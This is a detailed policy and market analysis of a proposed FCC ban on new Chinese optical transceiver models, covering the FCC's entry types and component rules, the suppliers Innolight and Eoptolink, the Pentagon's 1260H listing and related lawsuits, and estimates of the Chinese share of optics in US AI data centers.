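Hardware changes are more difficult. The FCC has granted some router makers one-year waivers to replace parts that were in short supply. It is now considering a general rule that would let manufacturers swap a component for another in the same position, as long as the swap did not improve the device or replace a US-produced part with a foreign one. A Chinese module maker could then replace a Japanese laser, but not an American one, with a Chinese laser. One of the proposed conditions would restrict the relief to producer-based entries, although the FCC introduces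 the conditions as applying to production-location entries. This looks like a drafting error, and the FCC would have to fix it before transceiver makers could rely on the rule.

### The rule on components

The FCC's rule on "logic-bearing" components, which the FCC (2026) called "smart" components in its press release, is part of a July 2026 order, FCC 26-50. A listed company's part blocks a device only if the FCC would also have refused the device had that company built all of it.

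The FCC's definition of logic-bearing hardware neither names transceivers nor exempts them, so headlines saying they had escaped this order were misleading. A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals above 9,000 cycles per second, or uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The definition explicitly includes modules and sub-assemblies. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026) notes that only "dumb" parts, such as purely mechanical ones, fall outside it. A fast transceiver almost certainly qualifies because it has a DSP and a microcontroller, as the commentary republished by 观察者网 also concludes. Even a linear module without a DSP would probably qualify because of its microcontroller.

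The order therefore already affects some transceivers, but not Innolight's, because Innolight is not on the list. The FCC would probably refuse to authorize a new switch with a Huawei optical module, or a new American transceiver with a Huawei chip.

The FCC limited the component rule to producer-based entries because the rule depends on a named producer. The agency reasons that a company judged dangerous as the maker of a whole device is about as dangerous as the maker of its chips. An entry for "routers produced in a foreign country" is not based on a judgment about any particular company. If the component rule applied to that entry, a Taiwanese or German company that made routers at home could have its chips banned from unrelated American products.

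Several proposals published with the order could affect transceivers further:

- **Parts lists.** Applicants for certification would have to name the producer and place of production of every component. The FCC also asks whether to require this only for critical parts, and gives optical transceivers as an example. A switch maker would then have to tell the agency whose modules it installs. The FCC estimates the cost at up to $10,000 per hardware product.
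- **All components.** The FCC would refuse any device with any part from a company on the Covered List, including parts without logic. It is also considering a softer version, in which the applicant could show that the part was harmless.
- **Expiry dates.** Authorizations now last indefinitely. The FCC asks whether ten years would be enough, which would make little difference to transceivers, since buyers move to faster models long before that.

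The period for comments and replies ended on September 21, 2026.

### Five cases

The table shows how two entries would apply to five cases. One is based on the producer and names Innolight, and the other is based on the place of production and covers all foreign-produced transceivers. The results are for new models and depend on the FCC keeping its present rules.

| Case | Entry naming Innolight | Entry for foreign-produced transceivers |
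|---|---|---|
| Innolight module made in China | Barred | Barred without a Conditional Approval |
| Innolight module made in Thailand | Barred | Barred without a Conditional Approval |
| US company's module made abroad | Allowed, unless Innolight helped produce it or supplied a logic-bearing part | Barred without a Conditional Approval |
| Module made by a US company in the United States with Chinese parts | Allowed, unless Innolight supplied a logic-bearing part | Barred if it fails the domestic end product test |
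| US-branded switch sold with Innolight modules | Modules barred; the switch depends on the wording of the entry | Modules barred without a Conditional Approval; switch allowed |

Both entries would bar an Innolight module made in China, but the production-location entry would let Innolight apply for an exemption. Its chances would be poor. Morrison Foerster reports that most approvals so far have gone to companies based in the United States or allied countries. The Defense Department, which might decide on the application, added at least one major transceiver producer to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter.

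Making modules in Thailand would not help Innolight under either type of entry. A producer-based entry would cover the company and its subsidiaries wherever they make the modules, and a production-location entry would cover modules made in any foreign country. The Thai factory would help only if officials wrote an entry for modules "produced in China", unlike the entries so far. Even then, moving final assembly might not be enough, because the FCC may also consider where a company designed the module and who controls its firmware, according to the commentary republished by 观察者网.

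The choice of entry matters most for a US company's module made abroad. An NVIDIA module from Malaysia would be lawful under an entry naming Innolight, provided that Innolight had no major part in making it. Under an entry based on production location, NVIDIA would need a Conditional Approval and a plan to move production to the United States. The modules' labels would be more useful for enforcing the production-location entry, because NVIDIA prints the country of origin on its transceivers (it gives China and Malaysia as examples), which does not show which company ran the factory.

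If a module were made in the United States with Chinese parts, an entry naming Innolight would allow Chinese lenses, housings and circuit boards from other companies. The production-location entry would count the cost of all foreign parts, including Japanese ones. Whether the module was banned would also depend on the off-the-shelf exception.

If Innolight opened a factory in Texas, the entry naming the company would still bar the modules made there. The production-location entry looks broader because it covers the whole world, but it would allow those modules if they passed the domestic end product test, unless the FCC decided that Chinese design made them foreign.

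If a US-branded switch were sold with Innolight modules packed loose in the same box, the importer would need authorization for both the modules and the switch. If the switch maker had already installed the modules, it might try to rely on the exemption for subassemblies, but covered equipment cannot use exemptions.

The component rule determines whether the FCC could authorize the switch itself. If the entry covered only "optical transceivers produced by Innolight", the rule would not block the switch, because the FCC would still authorize a switch made by Innolight itself. If the entry covered all of Innolight's communications equipment, as the Huawei entry does for telecommunications equipment, the FCC would refuse to authorize a new switch containing Innolight modules. An entry based on where equipment is produced would never trigger the component rule. In all three cases, the vendor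 could sell the switch with empty sockets and let the buyer find other modules.

If officials followed the drone precedent and used both kinds of entry at once, the stricter answer in each row would apply.

### The dispute over banning whole categories

In *The FCC Covered List* (October 2026), Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines the shift from listing high-risk suppliers to restricting entire categories of foreign technology, and what it means for national security, American businesses and global supply chains. Industry groups and security advocates had already argued about this in their comments to the FCC.

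CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications companies, wants the FCC to target identifiable threats instead of broad product groups. It estimates that the Covered List actions of 2026 could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC also adopts its proposals. On its blog, Project DisCo, the association attributes about $4.4 billion to restrictions based on place of production and objects that equipment from a close ally does not pose the same risk as equipment from an adversary. These estimates come from an opponent of the policy and do not show what adding transceivers to the list would cost. But the objection applies to transceivers too, as the Malaysian module shows. Granting Conditional Approvals generously would address part of the objection, but it would bring paperwork, delay and uncertainty about renewal.

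The president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), another Washington think tank, objects that the router listing abandoned the process the FCC used for Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022. In the president's view, that process was more deliberate, more targeted and more likely to survive in court.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) thinks the FCC has been too cautious. FDD (2026) points to thousands of authorized devices still in use that contain components from companies on the Covered List. It also asks the FCC to bar every component from a listed company or sector. If the FCC applied this to a production-location entry for transceivers, it would close the gap in the fifth case, because a switch with foreign modules could no longer get authorization. The FCC rejected a ban on all components in July, partly because it could force manufacturers to redesign many products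 and cause shortages, but it is now seeking comments on the idea again.

FCC officials might not want to rely on company names, because a manufacturer can get its equipment approved under another name. In 2024, researchers exposed security flaws in doorbell cameras from the Chinese company Eken. Less than two weeks after an FCC commissioner began asking retailers about the cameras, Converge Beauty obtained new FCC IDs for identical ones, in a filing signed by Eken employees. A ban on Innolight alone would invite similar attempts. But companies can also lie about where they make a product. In July 2026, the FCC accused Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming that its drones were American-made. The FCC found out only because the company had volunteered the name of a US assembler, which denied having built them.

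## Which Chinese suppliers would be affected?

The ban would most affect Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, the two largest Chinese transceiver makers, which each earn about 95% of their revenue outside China. If the rule covered all Chinese companies, it would also stop smaller makers such as Accelink, Source Photonics and Huagong Tech from selling new models in the US. Of these five, only Innolight is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it identifies as Chinese military companies.

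### Shares of the world market

Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese makers together took around 60% of world revenue from data-center transceivers in 2025. Innolight, the largest supplier, had about 27%. Coherent, a US company, came second with about 17%, ahead of China's Eoptolink. Lumentum, also American, had about 6%.

Eoptolink's share was probably close to Coherent's. Its total revenue in 2025 was 65% of Innolight's, and 65% of Innolight's 27% share is 17.5%. Counterpoint ranks Eoptolink below Coherent, so the true figure is probably slightly lower, perhaps because some of Eoptolink's modules go to telecom networks. The table uses 17% for Eoptolink, and the figures in the last two rows come from subtraction.

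| Supplier | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|
| Innolight (China) | about 27% |
| Coherent (US) | about 17% |
| Eoptolink (China) | about 17%, inferred |
| Lumentum (US) | about 6% |
| All other Chinese makers | about 16%, inferred |
| All other non-Chinese makers | about 17%, inferred |

The two Chinese leaders are stronger in the modules that AI clusters use most. Together they hold more than 60% of the world market for modules of 800G and above, according to figures from the market research firm LightCounting, reported by The Next Web, which cites the Chinese magazine Caixin.

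LightCounting also counts seven Chinese companies among the world's top ten makers of optical modules, while the Foundation for American Innovation counts eight. The two organizations may have used different years, or classified a company with roots in both China and the US differently. Most of the top ten are much smaller than the leaders. In 2024 the fifth-largest specialized maker of transceivers for data communications had only 3.5% of world revenue, according to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

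### Zhongji Innolight

Almost all of Innolight's revenue comes from transceivers, which brought in 41.36 billion of its 41.78 billion yuan (about $6.2 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Zhongji Innolight's H1 2026 net profit surges* (2026). Counterpoint attributes the company's lead mainly to orders from North American cloud companies for 800G and early 1.6T modules.

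Customers outside China accounted for 95% of revenue in that half-year. The United States alone accounted for 57.3% in 2025 and 61.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' summary of the company's draft prospectus (*China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing*, DealStreetAsia, 2026). Roughly a third of Innolight's revenue therefore comes from other foreign countries. Some modules sold there may end up in US data centers, for example if a server maker in Asia installs them before shipping, so the US figure may understate how much Innolight depends on American demand.

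China Daily's *Mainland's Innolight is said to confidentially file for $3b HK listing* (2026) names NVIDIA as a customer of Innolight, the only US customer named in press reports. Innolight may therefore make some of NVIDIA's LinkX modules.

Zhongji Innolight took its present form through an acquisition in 2017, according to the financial news site Caproasia. Its annual report, *2024年度报告* (2025), names Liu Sheng as the person in charge and bases the dividend on about 1.1 billion shares. The company has long traded in Shenzhen, and on July 30, 2026, five days before Reuters reported the draft ban, it also began trading in Hong Kong. It issued 54.5 million shares there, less than 5% of the enlarged total, and raised a net $6.74 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *IPO fundraising leader Zhongji Innolight stumbles in trading debut*.

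Half of Innolight's new shares went to 35 cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before a sale opens. These included sovereign wealth funds, large asset managers and technology companies, all of which agreed to hold their shares for six months, according to a note by the Singapore broker Phillip Nova. They invested less than two months after the Pentagon named Innolight a Chinese military company.

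Innolight plans to spend part of the money on expanding production worldwide. Counterpoint reports that the company already runs high-volume automated lines in Thailand, where it can assemble, align, test and ship modules for US buyers. According to Phillip Nova, Innolight mainly serves customers who want modules made outside mainland China through TeraHop, a subsidiary in Singapore and Thailand. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, backed a $517 million capital injection into TeraHop.

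Factories in Thailand help Innolight with tariffs on Chinese goods, but they would probably not exempt its modules from an FCC ban. Counterpoint expects that a ban based on corporate ownership would push Chinese vendors toward restructuring or joint ventures. TeraHop already has outside investment, but that might not be enough to avoid a ban if Innolight still designed the modules and controlled their firmware.

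### Eoptolink

Gao Guangrong founded Eoptolink in 2008, according to Caproasia. Bamboo Works' *Optical communications leader Eoptolink plans Hong Kong listing* reports that the company sells 100G to 1.6T modules for data centers and telecom networks. Like Innolight, Eoptolink trades in Shenzhen. In July 2026 it filed for a second listing in Hong Kong that could raise up to $5 billion.

Eoptolink grew faster than its larger rival, Innolight, in 2025. Its revenue rose 187% to 24.84 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Eoptolink Technology (300502) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), while Innolight's rose 60% to 38.24 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhongji Innolight seeks 55 billion Hong Kong listing* (2026). Eoptolink's revenue therefore went from just over a third of Innolight's in 2024 to nearly two thirds in 2025.

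Nearly all of that growth came from abroad. Overseas sales made up 96% of Eoptolink's revenue in 2025, and the Foundation for American Innovation puts the 2024 share at 78%. If both figures are right, overseas sales more than tripled, from about 6.7 billion to 23.9 billion yuan, while sales inside China fell by half, to about 1 billion yuan.

The Foundation says most of both companies' foreign revenue comes from North America, though press coverage does not give a separate figure for Eoptolink's US share. The Next Web's *The AI boom's least glamorous winner just filed for a $5bn listing* (2026) names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as customers. Eoptolink also makes modules in Thailand, where it recently opened the second phase of its plant.

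| | Innolight | Eoptolink |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 38.24 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion) | 24.84 billion yuan (about $3.7 billion) |
| Net profit in 2025 | 11.58 billion yuan | 9.53 billion yuan |
| Revenue from outside China | 95% (first half of 2026) | 96% (2025) |
| US customers named in the press | NVIDIA | Google, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Overseas factories | Thailand | Thailand |
| On the 1260H list | Since June 2026 | No |

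Neither company could easily sell its newest modules in China instead. US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Counterpoint says this limits them to less dense clusters that use 100G and 400G modules. It estimates that the leading Chinese module makers get more than 90% of their 800G and 1.6T revenue from overseas buyers, mainly US hyperscalers.

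If the ban covered only new models, both companies would lose US sales gradually, each time buyers moved to a faster module.

### Accelink, Source Photonics and other makers

Counterpoint names Accelink and Source Photonics alongside the two leaders. Accelink is a state-controlled company based in Wuhan. Source Photonics began as an American company and now belongs to Dongshan Precision, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Its American origin could make it hard to classify under a ban on Chinese transceivers. An entry covering Chinese-owned companies would include it, but one naming only the biggest suppliers might not.

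Huagong Tech, a manufacturer founded in 1999 and listed in Shenzhen since 2000, aims to ship 13 million to 15 million optical modules for AI in 2026, according to China Daily. It has already sold all the 800G and 1.6T modules it can make through the end of the year. At four modules per GPU, its 2026 target would supply about 3.3 million to 3.8 million GPUs. Huagong has been adding capacity in Thailand, Vietnam, Hungary and South Korea to increase its overseas sales, and it too plans to list in Hong Kong.

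Huagong's order book does not show how much it sells to the United States, so its exposure to the ban is hard to judge. If its customers are mostly Chinese, it could lose little directly, though Innolight and Eoptolink might compete harder for those customers.

Bamboo Works names TFC Optical, Innolight and Eoptolink as China's three leading optical communications stocks. TFC mainly supplies components to module makers, so a ban on finished transceivers would not explicitly cover its parts. But TFC would lose business if its customers in China sold fewer modules, and a US manufacturer trying to pass the FCC's domestic end product test would have a reason to avoid its parts.

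### Parts from the United States and Japan

Innolight and Eoptolink use DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell, which Counterpoint calls a US duopoly, and lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. Lumentum and Coherent therefore supply the Chinese companies and also compete with them. If a ban moved orders to their own modules, they could put their lasers into those instead. Lumentum has a larger position in laser components than in finished modules, so its 6% share of module revenue understates what it has at stake as a supplier.

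Eoptolink's products cost about 13 billion yuan to make in 2025, when its gross margin was 47.8%. Patel and colleagues estimated that DSPs make up 20 to 30% of the parts cost of a typical module. If DSPs made up the same share of Eoptolink's production costs, the company paid Broadcom and Marvell between 2.6 billion and 3.9 billion yuan (about $380 million to $570 million) for them. The real amount is probably lower, because production costs also include labor and equipment.

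Counterpoint argues that a ban would disrupt an interdependent system. This is most convincing for the short term, when a lost Chinese module might have no replacement and its DSP would go unsold. Later, Broadcom and Marvell could sell DSPs to Coherent and other Western makers, whose modules would usually need them too. The US chipmakers would lose sales only to the extent that the industry made fewer modules overall.

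The Chinese companies contribute manufacturing skill. Counterpoint says that Innolight's advantage comes from managing heat, aligning parts to within nanometers, and getting a high proportion of working modules from each production run, as well as from cheap labor.

### How Innolight joined the Pentagon's list

The 1260H list is named after a section of the 2021 defense authorization act that requires the Pentagon to name "Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States. *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the broad definition covers companies owned by, controlled by or merely affiliated with certain Chinese military, security or other government bodies. It also covers contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of combining civilian and military industrial development.

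In an October 2025 letter to the congressional defense committees, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg recommended adding eight companies to the list, including Innolight and Eoptolink, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Pentagon published an updated list in February 2026 but immediately withdrew it without explanation. On June 8 it released a substantially similar list that added Innolight but not Eoptolink.

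The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) explains Innolight's listing in one sentence. It says that SASAC, the body that supervises China's state-owned companies, indirectly owns Innolight, and that Innolight is directly affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The notice does not give the size of the state's stake or describe the affiliation.

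The Pentagon made more serious claims about some other companies, such as the router maker TP-Link, which it described as directly affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and as a contributor to military-civil fusion. In Innolight's entry, the Pentagon made neither claim and did not allege that the company supplied the Chinese military or tampered with a product.

The notice does not explain why Eoptolink is not on the list. The Pentagon may have lacked evidence that the company met the definition, or may not have finished its review. It must update the list at least once a year, so it could still add Eoptolink.

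### What the listing prohibits

A 1260H listing does not stop private US companies from buying a company's products. Its direct effects are mainly on the Pentagon's own purchases, and WilmerHale gives two dates:

- Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts for goods, services or technology with a listed company or one that it controls.
- From June 30, 2027, the Pentagon also may not buy a listed company's products through someone else.

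The second restriction has an exception for components. The Pentagon could not buy spare Innolight modules from a reseller after June 2027, but it could probably still buy a switch that contained them. An FCC ban would be much stricter for new models, because it would apply to every US buyer.

Being on the list has other legal consequences. The Pentagon may not sign certain contracts with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed company. Congress has required the president to report within two years on whether any Chinese company on the list belongs on a separate Treasury list. If Treasury added Innolight, Americans could no longer trade its shares, which would matter more now that it has sold stock to international investors.

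Innolight's 1260H listing means that at least one security agency has already decided the company has troubling ties to the Chinese state. Officials could cite those ties in a determination about transceivers, but the listing does not itself put Innolight on the FCC's Covered List. The Foundation for American Innovation says a 1260H listing is generally the first step toward a ban on government purchases, and sometimes on purchases by the public.

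### Innolight's denial and other companies' lawsuits

Electronics360 notes that Innolight denied being a Chinese military company. In its draft prospectus, Innolight said its products were for commercial technology, not military use. It added that the US list of such companies was not a sanctions list and did not by itself restrict sales to US customers or trading in its shares.

Innolight said in July, only weeks after the listing, that no customer had canceled, suspended, reduced or delayed orders to a material extent since then. Most orders for the following months were probably already in place. Buyers could still avoid Innolight in later rounds of qualification, the testing they do before accepting a supplier's module.

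A listed company can ask the Pentagon to reconsider by sending evidence that the decision lacked a sufficient basis or that circumstances have changed. It can also sue, as several companies listed in similar terms have done. Press reports on those lawsuits do not mention one by Innolight.

When WilmerHale wrote its alert in June, the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of the list. The companies have since done better. Late in August, the memory-chip maker CXMT sued to get off the list. *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), a South China Morning Post report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, who saw recent rulings as a sign that judges were willing to examine the government's evidence. (Alibaba, which has its own case against the Pentagon, owns the newspaper.)

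In late October, a judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction suspending some of the defense-contract restrictions tied to the list, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing other media. Novogene, a biotechnology company, sued on November 3, arguing that the Pentagon had given it no notice or chance to respond.

The Pentagon's clearest defeat was over WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company that it had also described as indirectly owned by SASAC. Chief Judge Boasberg found that the department had confused the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). A fund can put a tenth of its money into a large company and still own only a tiny part of it. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November under a court order.

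Innolight could use that ruling if the Pentagon based the claim of state ownership in Innolight's entry on a similar calculation, but the public notice does not show how the Pentagon reached it. The CXMT case may be more relevant to the rest of the entry. The Pentagon listed CXMT for its affiliations with MIIT and SASAC, and Shi expects the case to test whether such broad ties are enough to justify a listing.

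A court victory for Innolight would have only a limited effect on the transceiver ban. It would remove one piece of evidence against the company, but the FCC could still act on a separate determination about it. An entry for all foreign-produced transceivers would not depend on whether Innolight has military ties.

### What the companies said about the draft

The Chinese companies responded cautiously when Reuters reported on the draft in August 2026. Innolight said the FCC had issued no relevant document, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026), which summarizes coverage by the Chinese outlet Yicai. Eoptolink said it was monitoring the situation and could not verify the report. TFC said it was assessing the possible impact.

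Innolight's statement did not contradict Reuters, which had described an unpublished draft.

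## How much of the optics in US AI data centers is Chinese?

There appears to be no public count, by maker or country, of the optical transceivers installed in US data centers. Sales figures suggest that Chinese companies make roughly 60 to 80% of the 800G and faster modules that US operators now buy. Their share of all installed modules is probably lower, perhaps 50 to 70%, because slower modules come from a wider range of suppliers.

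Even data center operators may not know how much of their optics is Chinese. Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a guide from a parts distributor, says that most buyers' parts lists do not record who actually built each module. The FCC can't provide the figures either, because it has no database of products that suppliers authorize by declaration. Any estimate for the United States therefore has to start from world sales.

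### Why the world figures differ

Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese makers supply nearly two-thirds of the world's data-center transceivers and take about 60% of the revenue. Cignal AI, a Boston market research firm, also estimates their share of revenue at roughly 60% in *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026). TrendForce's estimate, which I-Connect007 published, is 56%. Digital Citizen's *FCC Considers Ban on Chinese Optical Transceivers* puts China's share of shipments at more than 70%.

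Frost & Sullivan provides the most detailed figures in *Industry Overview*, a chapter of a Wuhan transceiver maker's draft Hong Kong prospectus. The eight largest Chinese suppliers account for 57% of world revenue from all transceivers, including those for telecom networks. This is a minimum for the Chinese share, because the table groups smaller Chinese companies under "others".

| Source | Chinese share | What it measures |
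|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | nearly two-thirds | Units of data-center transceivers |
| Counterpoint Research | about 60% | Revenue from data-center transceivers, 2025 |
| Cignal AI | roughly 60% | Revenue from data-center optical components, first quarter of 2026 |
| *Industry Overview* (Frost & Sullivan) | at least 57% | Revenue from all transceivers, 2025 |
| I-Connect007 (TrendForce) | about 56% | Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 |
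| Digital Citizen | more than 70% | Shipments; origin unclear |

TrendForce estimated production capacity, not sales, though Martindale's article describes the estimate in its headline as a "56% global market share". Chinese makers' share of sales could be higher or lower than their share of capacity, depending on how much of their capacity they used compared with their rivals.

If Chinese makers sell two-thirds of the units for 60% of the revenue, their average module costs about 25% less than other makers' modules. With 65% of the units, the difference would be nearer 20%. Chinese makers may charge less for similar modules, or they may sell a larger share of slower, cheaper ones. Counterpoint's two figures aren't enough to tell which.

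Innolight's transceiver revenue in 2025 was 37.5 billion yuan, or 23% of Frost & Sullivan's total for all transceivers. Frost & Sullivan puts the market for data-center transceivers at 114.9 billion yuan (about $17 billion), so Innolight's share of that market would be 33% if it sold only to data centers. Counterpoint puts the share at 27%. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) gives a higher market total than Frost & Sullivan, probably because Cignal also counts some parts, such as lasers. Companies outside China make most of the high-end lasers, so the Chinese share of finished modules may be higher than Cignal's 60%.

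**Companies and factories.** None of these estimates measures how many modules come from factories in China. Frost & Sullivan's ranking counts the Wuhan company as Chinese, but the *Business* chapter of its prospectus describes a plant in Penang, Malaysia, that increasingly makes 800G and 1.6T modules. The company earned 67.9% of its 2025 revenue from North America. Coherent counts as American, although it does some of its manufacturing in China. If the ban covered only modules made in China, a share based on company nationality could greatly overstate the ban's effect.

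The figure of more than 70% of shipments has no clear origin. It could be a loose version of Counterpoint's two-thirds. Frost & Sullivan's data give a figure just above 70%, but for revenue rather than shipments, and only for modules of 800G and above.

### Dependence at each speed

The prospectus ranks companies separately by revenue from all transceivers, those of 400G and above, and those of 800G and above. The shares below come from subtracting the revenues in each ranking from those in the next broader one. The prospectus does not name the competitors, but its descriptions and revenue figures identify the top two as Innolight and Eoptolink.

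| Speed | World revenue in 2025 | Eight Chinese suppliers | Innolight and Eoptolink alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 400G | 48.9 billion yuan | 46% | 18% |
| 400G | 47.6 billion yuan | 48% | 30% |
| 800G and above | 65.3 billion yuan | 73% | 60% |

Dependence on Chinese suppliers rises steeply at 800G, and the two leaders account for all of the increase. The other six Chinese companies had a smaller share at 800G and above than at 400G. Coherent and Lumentum together had 9% of revenue at 800G and above, and makers outside the top ten had 18%. The total Chinese share was between 73% and 91%, depending on how many of those smaller makers are Chinese.

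No comparable ranking covers 1.6T alone. Counterpoint says Innolight dominates early orders, and Webull's *Interpretation of IPOs* describes the company as the first to launch 400G, 800G and 1.6T modules. The Chinese share at 1.6T is therefore probably at least as high as at 800G, though an early lead could shrink as rivals increase production.

The 1.6T modules were a small part of the market in 2025, but shipments are growing fast. Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) forecast in January that makers would ship more than 5 million in 2026. By June, Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) had raised the forecast to more than 10 million. Makers shipped almost 20 million modules of 400G and above in the first quarter of 2026, most of them 800G.

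A ban on new models would have the most effect at the speeds where US data centers depend most on Chinese suppliers. Fusion Worldwide rates the risk as low for 400G and existing 800G models, high for 1.6T, and highest for 3.2T and co-packaged optics. Cignal AI sees more risk at 800G than Fusion does, because makers will soon release cheaper versions and it thinks revised designs would count as new. The FCC's practice of requiring a new authorization for each new variant supports Cignal's view. Cignal expects 3.2T modules to enter production in 2028, with Innolight among the leading makers, so a ban could affect that whole generation from the start.

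### From the world market to the United States

Chinese suppliers' share of world sales can overstate their share outside China, because Chinese buyers mostly choose Chinese suppliers. China bought 42.9 billion yuan of the 161.8 billion yuan of transceivers sold worldwide in 2025, according to *Industry Overview*. If the eight Chinese companies supplied everything China bought, they had 42% of sales in the rest of the world, compared with 57% worldwide.

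This correction is much smaller for fast modules, because few of them go to China. Counterpoint estimates that the leading Chinese makers earn more than 90% of their 800G and 1.6T revenue abroad. Even if the eight companies earned 10% of that revenue at home and had no competitors there, their share outside China was still about 71%.

North American sales give a second check on the Chinese share. The United States accounted for 57.3% of Innolight's revenue in 2025, or about 21.9 billion yuan. Frost & Sullivan puts the whole North American transceiver market at 61.8 billion yuan, so Innolight's share was about 35%. Eoptolink does not publish its US sales, but if they made up the same proportion of its revenue as Innolight's, its share would be 23% and the two companies' combined share would be 58%.

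The 58% figure is rough and covers modules of all speeds. The two companies' share of data-center modules is probably higher, because Frost & Sullivan's total includes telecom equipment. The calculation also combines two sets of figures that may assign sales to regions differently. If an American company had modules delivered to a server factory in Asia, the sale might be counted as American in one set and Asian in the other.

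The Foundation for American Innovation makes the most direct claim about US data centers, writing that Innolight and Eoptolink supply "the bulk" of the high-speed transceivers in them. It gives no percentage. Its supporting evidence is the two companies' large sales to North America, which show how much they depend on American buyers but don't establish their share of the US market.

The claim is plausible for recent purchases of 800G modules, where the two companies have 60% of the world market. It is less certain for everything "running", because many 400G modules are still in use and the two companies had only 30% of world revenue at that speed. But the installed stock is changing quickly. TrendForce estimated that the world would need nearly 63 million modules of 800G and above in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025 (Zhitong Finance, *Jibang Consulting*, 2025). On that estimate, modules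 bought in 2026 would be more than 70% of the two-year total.

### Who makes NVIDIA's modules?

Fusion Worldwide writes that NVIDIA makes none of its own optics and that Innolight and Eoptolink supply roughly 60% of NVIDIA's 800G volume. It credits the 60% figure to Counterpoint Research. But the figure does not appear in Counterpoint's August analysis of the draft ban, which Fusion cites for other numbers, or in Counterpoint's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026), which repeats the firm's estimate for units worldwide.

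Counterpoint may have published the figure elsewhere or given it only to clients. Fusion may also have mistaken one of two other 60% figures for a claim about NVIDIA. Counterpoint puts the share of world revenue that goes to all Chinese makers at 60%, and in Frost & Sullivan's data Innolight and Eoptolink have 60% of world revenue at 800G and above.

Another seller's blog, 100GModules' *Top Optical Transceiver Manufacturers in 2026*, says Innolight alone gets more than half of NVIDIA's spending on modules. If both claims were right, Eoptolink would be a minor supplier to NVIDIA, but the two blogs measure different things and neither is strong evidence.

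According to Cignal AI, NVIDIA also relies heavily on Fabrinet, a non-Chinese contract manufacturer that builds mainly in Thailand. Cignal's January release listed NVIDIA among the companies catching up with Innolight in 800G shipments, so at least some rankings count modules under the brand that sells them. If Innolight built some of NVIDIA's modules, such a ranking would understate the Chinese share.

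It is therefore fairly safe to say that Innolight supplies NVIDIA with modules, as press reports on Innolight's share sale said, but not that Chinese companies make 60% of NVIDIA's modules. That percentage matters a great deal for a national estimate because many operators buy NVIDIA's modules together with its chips and switches.

### Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle

Cignal AI says that hyperscalers buy most of their optics from Chinese manufacturers, and that US hyperscalers account for more than 60% of Innolight's business. Innolight had $2.6 billion of data-center revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so they spent more than $1.5 billion with it that quarter.

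Google is the only buyer for which a separate estimate has been published. TrendForce expected Innolight and Eoptolink to get nearly 80% of Google's 2026 orders for modules of 800G and above, according to GMT8 Press. TrendForce put Google's needs at more than six million of these modules, based on forecast shipments of nearly four million TPUs, Google's own AI chips. On those figures, the two Chinese companies would supply Google with about 4.8 million modules that year. 100GModules later attributed roughly the same 80% to Innolight alone, apparently misreporting the TrendForce estimate.

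Google's dependence may continue into later products. Cignal says Innolight has publicly stated that it is taking part in a Google project for 2.4-terabit modules. These would be new models under almost any definition.

The evidence for the other four companies is much thinner:

- **Amazon and Microsoft** buy from Eoptolink, as The Next Web reported, but the amounts are not public.
- **Meta** lobbied against the measure alongside Amazon and Google, according to the follow-up Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November 2026, three months after news of the draft broke. This suggests that Meta expects to lose something, but not how many Chinese modules it buys.
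- **Oracle** is missing from the supplier lists and estimates that name the others. Its purchases could be large, especially through NVIDIA, but there is no public basis for a percentage.

Innolight's five largest customers provided 76% of its revenue in 2025 and 81.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a summary of its prospectus published on Webull. The largest customer spent 9.2 billion yuan in 2025, about 24% of Innolight's revenue. These figures don't show how much of the optics in US AI data centers is Chinese.

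The five together spent 29.1 billion yuan, about 7 billion more than Innolight's US revenue that year. Some of them must therefore be foreign companies, or American companies that buy through addresses abroad. If some are American companies buying this way, official US sales understate how many Innolight modules American operators use.

### How firm is the range?

The lower end of the 60 to 80% range for new purchases is close to Innolight and Eoptolink's estimated 58% share of the North American market. The Chinese share would also be at the lower end if NVIDIA, a very large buyer, got only 60% of its modules from Chinese companies. The upper end reflects Google's reported dependence on Chinese suppliers. The 71% calculated for fast modules outside China is near the middle, but that calculation leaves out smaller Chinese makers, so the true figure could be higher.

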